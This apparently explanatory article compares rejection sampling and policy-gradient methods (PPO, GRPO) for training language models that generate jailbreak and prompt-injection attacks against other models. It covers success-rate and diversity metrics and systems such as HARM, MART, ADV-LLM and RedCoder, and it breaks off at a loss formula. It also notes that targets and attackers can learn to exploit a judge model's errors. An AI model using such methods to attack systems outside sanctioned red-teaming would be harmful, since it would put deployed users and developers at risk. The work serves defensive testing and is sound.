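# Rejection sampling versus policy-gradient reinforcement learning for training adversarial prompt generators

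## What an adversarial prompt generator is and how it is scored

An adversarial prompt generator is a language model that writes prompts meant to make another language model misbehave. Developers use them for red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its failures before outsiders do. The failure may be an insulting reply, instructions for a crime, or an action that an AI agent takes because of instructions hidden in a web page it was reading (a prompt injection). Developers can use the prompts that work to identify what to fix, train the model to resist them, or test later versions.

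Developers can train the generator in two main ways. In rejection sampling fine-tuning, they sample many prompts from it, keep the ones that worked, and train it to make those prompts more likely. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), they raise or lower the probability of each sampled prompt according to how its score compares with a baseline. Both methods use the same loop of three models, and researchers compare the results with the same few measures.

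### The loop of attacker, target and judge

The model being trained, called the attacker, receives a description of a behavior, meaning a kind of harmful reply, and writes a prompt to elicit it. The target, the model under test, answers the prompt, and a judge scores the answer for harm. The judge can be a classifier built for the purpose or a general language model with written scoring rules. The score serves as the attacker's training signal, and the process repeats. This setup goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022). Tava (2026) ran a recent version in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. In each pass, a 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 behaviors, a smaller target answered all 1,536 prompts, and a classifier marked each answer as a success or a failure.

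People wrote adversarial prompts before models did, and they still do. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for people who break leading models. Siva Kumar (2026) describes Microsoft's alliance of outside testers in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. But hand-written tests are expensive, which limits their number and range. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of harmful behaviors, that manual testing cannot explore the full range of situations a model might face. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that a model can learn to resist a fixed collection of prompts and still be vulnerable to an attacker who changes strategy. A trained attacker can write hundreds of thousands of prompts, and its developers can retrain it against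 each new version of the target.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to find and patch exploits in its browser agent before criminals use them. According to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*, OpenAI said its attacker had found strategies that human-led testing missed, but declined to say whether the resulting fixes had measurably reduced successful attacks. In 2026 OpenAI built another in-house attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the system is too effective to release.

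Trained attackers probably complement human testers more than they replace them. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those written by attackers trained with reinforcement learning. The machine-written questions more often drew offensive replies without being offensive themselves, which suggests that people and models find different failures.

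### The attacker as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An attacker therefore defines a probability distribution over prompts, and π(x | b) denotes the probability that it produces prompt x when given behavior b. Training changes the model's weights, which changes the probabilities of the prompts.

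The reward is the judge's score of the target's reply y, written r(b, y). In Tava's experiments it is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues use a finer scale from 0 to 1, on which a reply earns points only if it is on topic and either harmful or detailed. In both cases the basic aim of training is to raise the expected reward

J = E[ r(b, y) ],

where the average runs over behaviors from a training list, prompts that the attacker samples, and replies that the target samples. Since most targets choose their words partly at random, the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the reward is a noisy measure of a prompt's quality.

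J does not reward variety, so an attacker that writes only one reliable prompt for each behavior reaches the maximum. The developer also usually cannot calculate how a small change of wording would change the score. Perez and colleagues designed their setup to work without access to the internals of the target or the judge. The attacker's trainer has only a set of prompts with a score for each, and rejection sampling and policy gradients are two ways of learning from that set.

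### Maximum likelihood and KL divergence

Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a set of texts by adjusting its weights to make those texts as probable as possible. The trainer minimizes the average of −log π(x | b) over the set, because the logarithm turns the product of many small token probabilities into a sum. If the attacker gives each token of a ten-token prompt a probability of 0.5, the whole prompt has a probability of about 0.001. Raising each token's probability to 0.8 raises the prompt's to about 0.11, roughly a hundredfold increase. Because probabilities must add up to one, making the set more probable makes prompts outside it less probable overall, even though training includes no examples of what to avoid. Rejection sampling fine-tuning applies this procedure to the attacker's own successes. Policy-gradient training often starts from a model already fine-tuned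 this way.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence of P from Q is the average, over prompts drawn from P, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each prompt is under P than under Q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if a starting model writes four prompts with probability 0.25 each, an attacker that writes only two of them, with probability 0.5 each, has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the starting model. An attacker that writes only one of them has a divergence of log 4, or about 1.39.

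KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P is the starting model and Q is an attacker that writes only one prompt, because P produces prompts that Q never would. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning in effect reduces KL(training set‖attacker), which penalizes the attacker for giving a low probability to any prompt in the set. Policy-gradient methods commonly subtract a KL penalty in the other direction, KL(attacker‖starting model), from the reward. This penalty counts only prompts the attacker still writes. It penalizes the attacker for narrowing its range of prompts, but the penalty is finite, so a high enough reward can outweigh it.

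### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. ASR@k is the share of behaviors for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Developers can use ASR to assess how good a typical prompt is and ASR@k to assess the risk from a persistent adversary.

Two attackers can have the same ASR but very different values of ASR@8. For example, attackers A and B each make eight attempts at each of 100 behaviors. A has a 10% chance of success on every attempt. B always succeeds on ten of the behaviors and never on the other 90. Both average 80 successes in 800 attempts, an ASR of 10%. But the probability that A fails all eight attempts at a given behavior is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, so its ASR@8 is about 57%, while B's is 10%.

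If the attempts are independent and p is the chance of success on a behavior, ASR@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over all behaviors. This expression rises steeply when p is small and then flattens, so for a given ASR, an attacker gets the highest ASR@k by spreading its successes evenly across behaviors. Independence is a strong assumption. Writing the same prompt eight times is no better than writing it once if the target always gives the same reply, as Mazeika and colleagues' targets do, but it gives the attacker eight chances if the target samples its replies at random.

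An attack with a higher ASR than another can have a lower ASR@k. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ADV-LLM with an attack that makes random surface changes to a request. ADV-LLM did better with one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by fifteen attempts.

For the same reason, success rates should not be compared when they are based on different numbers of attempts, though published work often does this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one method, using 392 replies per request, and 31% for another, using a single reply. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap is little evidence of which method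 is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack, sampling 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies highly random. The judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. A trained attacker's ASR@50 ought to exceed that kind of baseline before the training is credited for it.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) reverses the rule for combining attempts and counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. Its rate therefore falls as k grows, whereas ASR@k as defined above can only rise. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted length of the target's reply could alone change ASR by up to 30%. The judge matters even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), one attack scored 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge.

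ASR@k also has a ceiling. By the end of training, all three attackers in Tava's experiment had an ASR@8 of 100% on the test behaviors, so only their first-attempt success rates, which ranged from 58% to 81%, could still distinguish them. The first-attempt rate is imprecise, however, when the list of behaviors is short. In a follow-up experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that one attacker succeeded on 96% of its first attempts at 26 behaviors but on only 84% of all 208 attempts.

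### Measuring variety

A developer fixing one failure learns little from a thousand rewordings of the prompt that exposed it, so researchers measure how much an attacker's prompts differ, most often by shared wording, distance in meaning, or number of strategies. They can measure this across all prompts or only the successful ones. If all prompts count, an untrained model can score well by writing very varied prompts that almost never work.

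Self-BLEU measures how much an attacker's prompts repeat one another's wording, with higher values meaning more repetition. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in one text recur in reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it to each prompt, using the attacker's other prompts as the references. For each test question, Perez and colleagues took the highest score against any of 1,000 others. More references give more chances of a match, so values are comparable only between samples of equal size. Self-BLEU does not detect prompts that express the same idea in different words.

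Tava's follow-up experiment shows how large that gap can be. A related measure, based on shared three-word sequences, stayed within a few percent of its starting value throughout training. Over the same period, the distance in meaning between prompts for the same behavior fell by about half, and more than 80% of the prompts came to open with the same four words.

Researchers measure distance in meaning with an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, such that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is zero when the vectors point the same way. Researchers average this distance over all pairs of prompts. Tava averages it within each behavior, then divides by the untrained attacker's value to get the share of the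 original spread that remains after training.

The average distance between pairs doesn't show how the prompts group. It is 0.20 for eight prompts that all lie 0.20 apart, and also for two templates copied four times each, if the templates are 0.35 apart. The average also depends on prompt length. Even before training, Tava found distances of about 0.25 among the shortest prompts and 0.20 among the longest, so an attacker that learns to write longer prompts will look less varied for that reason alone. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the share of the spread that remained at the end of training rose from between 0.60 and 0.64 to between 0.67 and 0.72, so length accounted for part of the decline but not most of it.

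Cosine distance also mixes up an attack's goal and its style, so two prompts that follow the same template can lie far apart because they ask about different crimes. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) removed the part of each embedding that reflects the attack's goal and measured distance in what remains, which they take to be style. Two versions of their attacker scored almost the same on ordinary distance (0.15 and 0.14) but differed on style distance (0.38 and 0.48), although results varied a good deal between training runs. They also read the prompts and found that an attacker with seemingly high diversity scores had written attacks that were "fairly uniform to the human eye."

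Counting distinct strategies comes closest to what a developer wants to know. A person or a model labels each successful prompt with a strategy, such as role play or fictional framing, and the researcher counts the labels or checks how evenly the prompts are spread across them. The result depends on which labels are available. Tava used seven descriptions and gave each prompt the label of the nearest one, so a prompt that combined two techniques counted as one, and a new technique could be counted under an existing label. Labels also don't show repetition within a strategy. In one of Tava's training runs, the mix of strategies became more even, which would count as a gain in variety, but the mean embedding distance between prompts within each strategy fell from 0.21 to 0.13.

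### Four questions for a comparison

A developer choosing between rejection sampling fine-tuning and policy-gradient training needs to compare the strength and variety of the attacks each produces. Strength is measured by ASR and ASR@k, with equal numbers of attempts and the same judge. Variety should preferably be measured in more than one way, because an attacker can improve on one measure while getting worse on another. The developer also needs to know how well each method works when almost every prompt scores zero or the judge makes mistakes. Finally, the developer needs to know how many prompts the attacker must write, how many replies the target and judge must process, and how much computing the updates require.

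## Sampling many prompts and fine-tuning on the successes

Each round of rejection sampling fine-tuning has three steps: sample many prompts from the attacker, use a judge to select the successful ones, and fine-tune the attacker on them. Apart from the judge, the method needs only ordinary maximum-likelihood fine-tuning. Perez and colleagues trained one of their attackers this way.

1. The attacker writes n prompts for each behavior on a training list, and the judge scores the target's answers.
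2. The developer uses the scores to decide which prompts to keep.
3. The developer fine-tunes the attacker on the kept prompts.

The developer can then return to step 1 with the new attacker. Without step 3, the method is frozen best-of-n search, which finds attacks but doesn't improve the attacker. Versions of the method differ mainly in how developers select prompts and how many samples they draw for each behavior.

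### Selecting by threshold, by rank or by chance

The simplest rule is to keep every prompt the judge marks as a success or, if the judge gives graded scores, every prompt that scores above a threshold. The size of the training set then depends on how many prompts pass, and a hard behavior may contribute no examples.

Under best-of-n selection, the developer keeps one prompt per behavior, the highest-scoring of the n, even if it failed. The best failure may still be worth imitating if the score is graded, because it came closest to succeeding. When the score is only 0 or 1, the choice among failures is arbitrary, so it makes sense to add a threshold.

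Classical rejection sampling, the statistical method that gave the procedure its name, keeps each prompt at random, with a probability that depends on its score. Its purpose is to draw samples from a chosen distribution. Here that is the distribution that maximizes the expected reward minus a KL penalty,

E[ r(x) ] − α · KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting attacker and α sets the price of moving away from it. The solution is

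π*(x | b) ∝ π₀(x | b) · exp( r(x)/α ),

so each prompt's original probability grows by a factor that rises exponentially with its score. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, restate a long-known lemma about how to sample from it. If no score exceeds r_max, the developer draws prompts from π₀ and accepts each one with probability

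exp( (r(x) − r_max)/α ).

The accepted prompts are exact samples from π*, because the probability of drawing and accepting a prompt x is π₀(x | b) · exp(r(x)/α) times a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty optimizes the same objective, so in principle a developer can sample from its solution without computing a policy gradient. This assumes that a prompt always gets the same score, which is not true when the target model samples its replies. Also, although the samples are exact, the attacker that the developer fine-tunes on them only approximates their distribution.

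The practical obstacle is that most samples are discarded. Suppose 4% of prompts succeed, scores are 0 or 1, and α is 0.2. The developer accepts every success and accepts each failure with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. Fewer than 5% of samples survive, so a training set of 1,000 prompts takes about 21,500 samples. With α at 1, 39% survive, but only a tenth of those are successes. As α approaches zero, the rule becomes a threshold that accepts only successes. Anil and colleagues note that α is often small in practice, which is why developers tend to use best-of-n and similar rules that keep a fixed fraction of the samples.

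Those rules also involve an implicit KL penalty. Anil and colleagues, who call their framework GRAFT, show that keeping the top K samples out of n yields the solution to a KL-regularized problem in which a function of a sample's rank replaces its raw score. They experimented with image and molecule generators, but the mathematics applies to any model a developer can sample from.

### How far best-of-n goes

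The best of n prompts for a behavior is a success if any of them is, so its chance of success is the expression behind ASR@k, with n in place of k:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.04 and n = 16, the selected sample succeeds with probability 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or about 48%, compared with 4% for a single sample. Each additional sample adds less, and reaching 90% takes 57 samples.

Selection also moves the distribution of prompts away from the starting attacker. Let u be the share of the starting attacker's prompts that score lower than a given prompt. That prompt wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, so selection multiplies its probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning prompts gives the standard formula

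KL(best-of-n‖π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 16, it is about 1.84. The formula is exact when no two prompts have the same score and gives an upper bound when there are ties. For large n, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 to the value but doubles the number of replies that the target and the judge must process.

The table applies the three rules to the same 1,600 samples, 16 for each of 100 behaviors. It assumes that p is 0.04 for every behavior, that scores are 0 or 1, and that a prompt always gets the same score.

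| Rule | Prompts kept, on average | Share that are successes | KL divergence from the starting attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (successes only) | 64 | 100% | 3.22 |
| Probabilistic acceptance, α = 0.2 | 74 | 86% | 2.37 |
| Best of 16, ties broken at random | 100 | 48% | 0.87 |

A stricter filter gives cleaner training data and moves the attacker further from its starting point. The threshold also leaves about 52 of the 100 behaviors out of the training data, because none of the 16 prompts for each of them succeeded.

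Real attackers improve much more slowly than they would if fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-16 distribution perfectly, which would raise the single-attempt success rate from 4% to 48% in one round and to almost 100% in a second. This is partly because behaviors differ in difficulty. The formula holds for one behavior at a time, and using an average p can badly overstate the result. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-n search against Llama-3-8B using a frozen attacker with no special training. It succeeded on 7.5% of behaviors with one attempt per behavior, 49% with 120, and 66% with roughly 2,000. If every behavior had had a 7.5% chance on each attempt, 120 attempts would have broken more than 99.9% of them. Most of the early successes evidently came from a minority of easy behaviors, while p was close to zero for many others.

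### Why easy behaviors fill the training set

Uneven difficulty across behaviors also distorts the training data. With 100 samples each, a behavior with success probability p = 0.5 contributes about 50 successes, and one with p = 0.01 contributes about one. Fine-tuning gives every kept prompt equal weight, so the attacker trains mostly on behaviors it can already elicit.

The clearest measurement comes from mathematics, where a program can check every answer. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 counting problems, split almost evenly into easy, medium and hard by how often the model solved them before training. He sampled 192 solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones after removing exact duplicates. Hard problems made up about a third of the set but only 595 of the 7,961 kept solutions, or 7.5%. The model produced no correct solution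 to five of the problems.

A developer can cap the number of prompts kept per behavior. Best-of-n sets the cap at one. A cap stops easy behaviors from dominating the fine-tuning data but doesn't produce more successes on the hard ones. The developer can instead keep sampling each behavior until it has m successes, which takes m/p samples on average if each sample succeeds with probability p. For m = 10, that is 20 samples when p is 0.5 and 1,000 when p is 0.01. If p is zero, the sampling never ends.

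In *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025) derive a compromise, again for mathematics. They use the kept samples to estimate the ideal update, and divide a fixed number of samples among prompts to minimize the noise in that estimate. Prompt i adds noise of at most G²/(p·n), where p is its success rate, n is its number of samples and G is the typical size of the update from one of its successes. The sum of these bounds is smallest when n is proportional to G/√p. If G is the same for both, a behavior with p = 0.04 should get four times as many samples as one with p = 0.64. The easier behavior then yields four times as many successes, compared with sixteen times as many under equal sampling. The method also averages the update within each prompt before averaging across prompts, so a prompt with many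 successes has no more influence than one with few.

Applied as written, the rule would spend most of the budget on nearly impossible prompts, so Yao and colleagues add a term that brings the allotment back toward zero as p approaches zero. In their experiments, reallocation mainly sped up training, cutting the number of update steps by a factor of two to four. It raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 49.06% to 49.13% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

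Much of this should carry over to attackers, since the same arithmetic determines which samples are kept. But limiting hard prompts is harder to justify in red teaming. An unsolvable math problem is often mislabeled, whereas a behavior that the attacker can't yet elicit may involve the weakness the developer most needs to find. Discarding extreme cases also doesn't replace rebalancing. When Chaudhry removed the problems that the model had solved either every time or never in eight attempts, accuracy after fine-tuning was slightly lower (66.9% against 69.6%), but the gap was too small for him to conclude that the removal did harm.

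### Repeating the round

Sampling again from the improved attacker can produce successes that the original attacker almost never produced. Chaudhry tested this while holding the total number of samples fixed. One round with 192 samples per problem gave 66.9% accuracy, and three rounds with 64 samples per problem gave 70.1%. This 3.2-point gain is modest, since re-evaluating a model on a different machine sometimes changed its score by up to 2.3 points. The gain almost disappeared on problems harder than those in training. Repeated rounds also tend to narrow the range of prompts the attacker writes, because each round can reinforce only what the previous attacker wrote.

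The developer must also decide whether to keep data from earlier rounds. In *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained ADV-LLM, the attacker that Feng and colleagues later compared with random surface changes. They ran five rounds against a fixed target and fine-tuned in each round on all the successes collected so far. They also lowered the sampling temperature from 3.0 to about 1.0 by the fifth round. Higher temperatures make unlikely words more probable, so the attacker searched widely at first and then concentrated on what had worked. Its success rate with one attempt was 54% against Llama 2 and 68% against Llama 3, and with 50 attempts it was nearly 100% against all five open models.

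ADV-LLM combines filtering with a search procedure, so its results don't isolate the effect of filtering. As the attacker wrote, the search steered it toward text that made a compliant reply more probable, which required access to the target's output probabilities. During data collection, Sun and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Such a filter admits harmless or useless replies, and the attacker then learns to write prompts that elicit more of them.

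### HARM, a filtered attacker for conversations

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to multi-turn conversations. Its system, HARM, chooses the topic separately from carrying on the conversation. A language model first writes about 128,000 opening questions from a catalog of 2,255 specific risks. Because the catalog determines the opening topics, the attacker can't keep choosing the same one.

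Zhang and colleagues built the attacker by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to make models misbehave, training it to predict the human side instead of the model's replies. They then ran conversations against three targets that had resisted this first version well (Vicuna-7B, Beaver-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat). At each turn, the attacker wrote N candidate messages, the target answered each one, and a safety model scored the answers. They recorded the message that drew the least safe answer, added these messages to the human conversations, and fine-tuned the attacker on the mixture. They chose this method over PPO because online training on whole conversations would take a long time.

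The flipping rate is the share of conversations in which the safety score drops by at least a set amount from one turn to the next. On 2,000 test openings with five turns each, the rate rose for all three targets after the fine-tuning. It rose most for targets that had started with the lowest rates, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. On 100 openings against that model, GPT-3.5 prompted to act as an attacker did better than the first version of HARM's attacker but worse than the filtered version.

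The experiment supports the claim that a round of filtering improved the attacker, but the measure is narrow because a conversation that slides toward harm in small steps may never count as a flip. The same safety model selected the training messages and scored the test, so part of the gain may come from messages that exploit its mistakes. That model had scored only 72.5% on a public test of ranking replies by safety. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy-gradient attacker for comparison, so HARM can't show which method is stronger.

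Choosing the best message at each turn is also shortsighted. A harmless question may help elicit a harmful answer two turns later, but per-turn selection would discard it in favor of whichever message got the most harmful reply immediately.

### MART and the moving target

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system, used filtering to train the attacker and the target against each other. Both began as a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with basic instruction training. People supplied about 2,400 adversarial prompts, and 1,700 of them were used for training. In each round, the attacker received prompts that had worked before and wrote similar ones. The target answered them, and a reward model rated the answers for safety.

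Ge and colleagues kept each prompt whose answer scored below a safety cutoff. They then fine-tuned the attacker to produce that prompt when given the older prompt that had inspired it. The attacker therefore learned to turn one working prompt into another, rather than a description of a behavior into a prompt. Meanwhile, they fine-tuned the target on its own answers that scored high for both safety and helpfulness.

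Over four rounds, the share of the attacker's new prompts that drew unsafe answers went from 29.7% to 31.9%, 20.3% and 10.2%. These figures depend on both models, since the target was changing too. The small rise in the second round suggests that the attacker at first improved about as fast as the target, and the later fall shows the target improving faster. Because the attacker learned only from its successes, a safer target left it with less training data. At about 10%, it produced too few successes to train on, and Ge and colleagues stopped.

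They also tried an attacker that received a few example prompts but no training. It drew the fewest unsafe answers of the attackers they compared, and the target trained against it improved the least. These results are the study's best evidence that updating the attacker mattered. They left reinforcement learning for future work.

On held-out prompts written by people, the target's rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8% according to the reward model, but only from 17.2% to 8.0% according to human annotators. The same reward model was used to select the training data, so the target had probably learned in part to give answers that this particular model rates as safe.

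### Filtering in attackers since 2025

HARM and MART are no longer current methods. Several newer attackers still learn from filtered samples, but their developers use the filter differently.

*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains its attacker on the worst samples as well as the best. It scores alternative messages by how the conversation ends, which avoids HARM's shortsighted selection, and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the attacker to make the better message in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Over three rounds, the attacker's average success rate against six targets rose from 58% to 61% and then 64%. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) also trains an attacker with DPO, and removes duplicates from the training pairs so that the most common strategies don't crowd out the rest.

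Mo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RedCoder*, stay closer to the original method. Their attacker tries to make coding assistants write insecure code over several turns, and they fine-tuned it only on conversations that a vulnerability scanner had marked as successes. A separate model generated those conversations, using instructions and feedback on its previous attempts, so the attacker didn't learn from its own successes. Across four code models, the attacker elicited vulnerable code in 39% to 65% of conversations, compared with 9% to 24% for direct requests. This result doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the attacker also looks up written strategies during each conversation. Some of the 170 test tasks were also used in generating the training data.

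Other work uses imitation as a first step before reinforcement learning. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) starts with supervised fine-tuning on red-teaming conversations, to loosen the attacker's safety training and teach it the required format, and then switches to reinforcement learning. The largest documented effort also relies on reinforcement learning. Wallace (2026) reports in *GPT-Red* that OpenAI trained its attacker against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, using compute on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement learning runs.

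## Training the attacker by policy gradient

In policy-gradient training, the attacker (called the policy in reinforcement learning) learns from its failures as well as its successes, because each update makes prompts that score below the baseline less likely. The main versions differ in how they calculate the baseline and in how much one batch of samples can change the attacker.

### From the expected score to an update

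Training aims to raise the expected score J. For a single behavior b, let R(x) be the average score of prompt x over the replies the target might give. Then J is the sum of π(x | b) · R(x) over all possible prompts. Only π depends on the attacker's weights, so

∇J = Σ R(x) · ∇π(x | b),

where ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the weights. The developer can't compute a sum over every possible prompt. But the derivative of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so π · ∇log π can replace ∇π:

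∇J = Σ π(x | b) · R(x) · ∇log π(x | b) = E[ r · ∇log π(x | b) ].

This is an average over prompts that the attacker writes, so a batch of samples is enough to estimate it. For each prompt in the batch, the developer computes the change in weights that would make the prompt more likely and multiplies it by the prompt's score. The developer then averages the results over the batch. A single noisy score r can replace R(x) because r equals R(x) on average. The formula needs no derivatives of the target or the judge.

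### What a baseline does

If every score is positive, this update pushes up every prompt in the batch, and the better prompts gain only because they get a harder push. Subtracting a baseline c from the score fixes this:

∇J = E[ (r − c) · ∇log π(x | b) ].

Subtracting c changes the noise in the update but not its average. The probabilities of all prompts add up to one, so their derivatives add up to zero, and the term containing c vanishes from the average.

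Suppose an attacker can write only two prompts, A and B, each with probability 0.5, and they score 0.9 and 0.8. The attacker has a single adjustable weight, and ∇log π is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. The true gradient is 0.025. Without a baseline, one sample gives an estimate of 0.45 if the attacker writes A and −0.40 if it writes B, so the developer needs many samples to find out that A is slightly better. Subtracting a baseline of 0.85 from the scores makes both estimates exactly 0.025.

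The advantage is the reward r minus the baseline c. A good baseline varies with the behavior, since a score of 0.3 is poor for an easy behavior and excellent for a hard one.

### Actor-critic training

One way to get such a baseline is to train a second model, called the value model or critic, to predict the score. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains the attacker and the critic together. Perez and colleagues used A2C to train their reinforcement learning attackers, starting from the 280-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on successful questions.

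The critic was a small network on top of the attacker's last layer. After every token, it predicted the prompt's final score, so each token can have its own advantage. If the critic predicts 0.1 at the start of a prompt and 0.6 after a promising opening, and the prompt scores 1, the first token has an advantage of 0.9 and the token after the opening has 0.4.

The reward was −log(1 − q), where q is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive. It is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 4.6 when q is 0.99, so the attacker gained far more from replies the judge rated almost certainly offensive than from borderline ones. A prompt without a question mark scored −3, which kept the attacker writing questions.

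### PPO: several updates from one batch

Each update changes the attacker's distribution, so the old samples no longer come from it. Strictly, the developer should discard them and sample again, which means running the target and the judge again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced PPO to get several updates out of each batch, because repeating the ordinary update on the same samples often damaged the policy.

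PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current attacker and its probability under the attacker that wrote the batch. For a token with advantage A, training maximizes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With ε at 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the expression grows until ρ reaches 1.2 and is flat after that, so making the token more likely brings no further gain. With an advantage of −1, it is flat once ρ falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum lets the update still correct a token that has moved the wrong way. For example, if a token with advantage +1 has fallen to a ratio of 0.5, the update still raises its probability. Even with clipping, the ratio can leave the interval, because updates for other tokens change the same weights.

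Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and clipping at 0.1 and 0.3 averaged 0.76 and 0.70. Penalizing the KL divergence from the previous policy instead gave averages between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The policies were tiny networks controlling simulated bodies, so the experiment supports clipping in general but doesn't show which ε suits a language model.

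PPO usually also uses a value model, or critic, which predicts the final score. PPO's standard advantage estimate for a token blends the change in the critic's prediction after that token with the difference between the final score and the critic's prediction before it. Giving more weight to the change in prediction reduces noise but makes the attacker more dependent on the critic's errors.

### GRPO: the group as baseline

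GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same behavior, and the group's average score is the baseline. Dropping the value model saves memory, since it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

There is also a statistical argument for dropping the value model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that a value model is hard to train when only the last token earns a reward, as is usual for attackers. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds that variety is a property of whole prompts, so a token-by-token critic estimates it badly. The paper also argues that GRPO copes better with sparse rewards, but this is less convincing because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which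 every prompt fails.

GRPO gives every token in a prompt the same advantage, so it can't credit individual tokens. It also needs more samples for each behavior. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per input than other methods, because an advantage is meaningful only relative to the rest of the group.

Tava used groups of 16 and calculated the advantage of prompt i as

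Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + η),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 2 of the 16 prompts succeed. The mean is 2/16 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Each success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. The two successes together weigh +5.29 and the 14 failures −5.29, so the group's advantages cancel out.

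| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total weight on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage, so a lone success early in training has great influence, whether it reflects a real weakness or a mistake by the judge. In three of Tava's runs, groups with exactly one success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates. Their share was below 8% by the last three updates.

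When a reward has several parts, adding the raw scores before dividing by the standard deviation can leave the parts that vary less within the group with little effect on the total. Bullwinkel and colleagues score both the harm in the target's reply and the quality of the attacker's prompt. They standardize each score separately, add the results with chosen weights, and standardize again over the whole batch.

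### The loss in the November 2026 studies

Both of Tava's studies trained the attacker with the same GRPO loss. For one prompt with advantage A, it is

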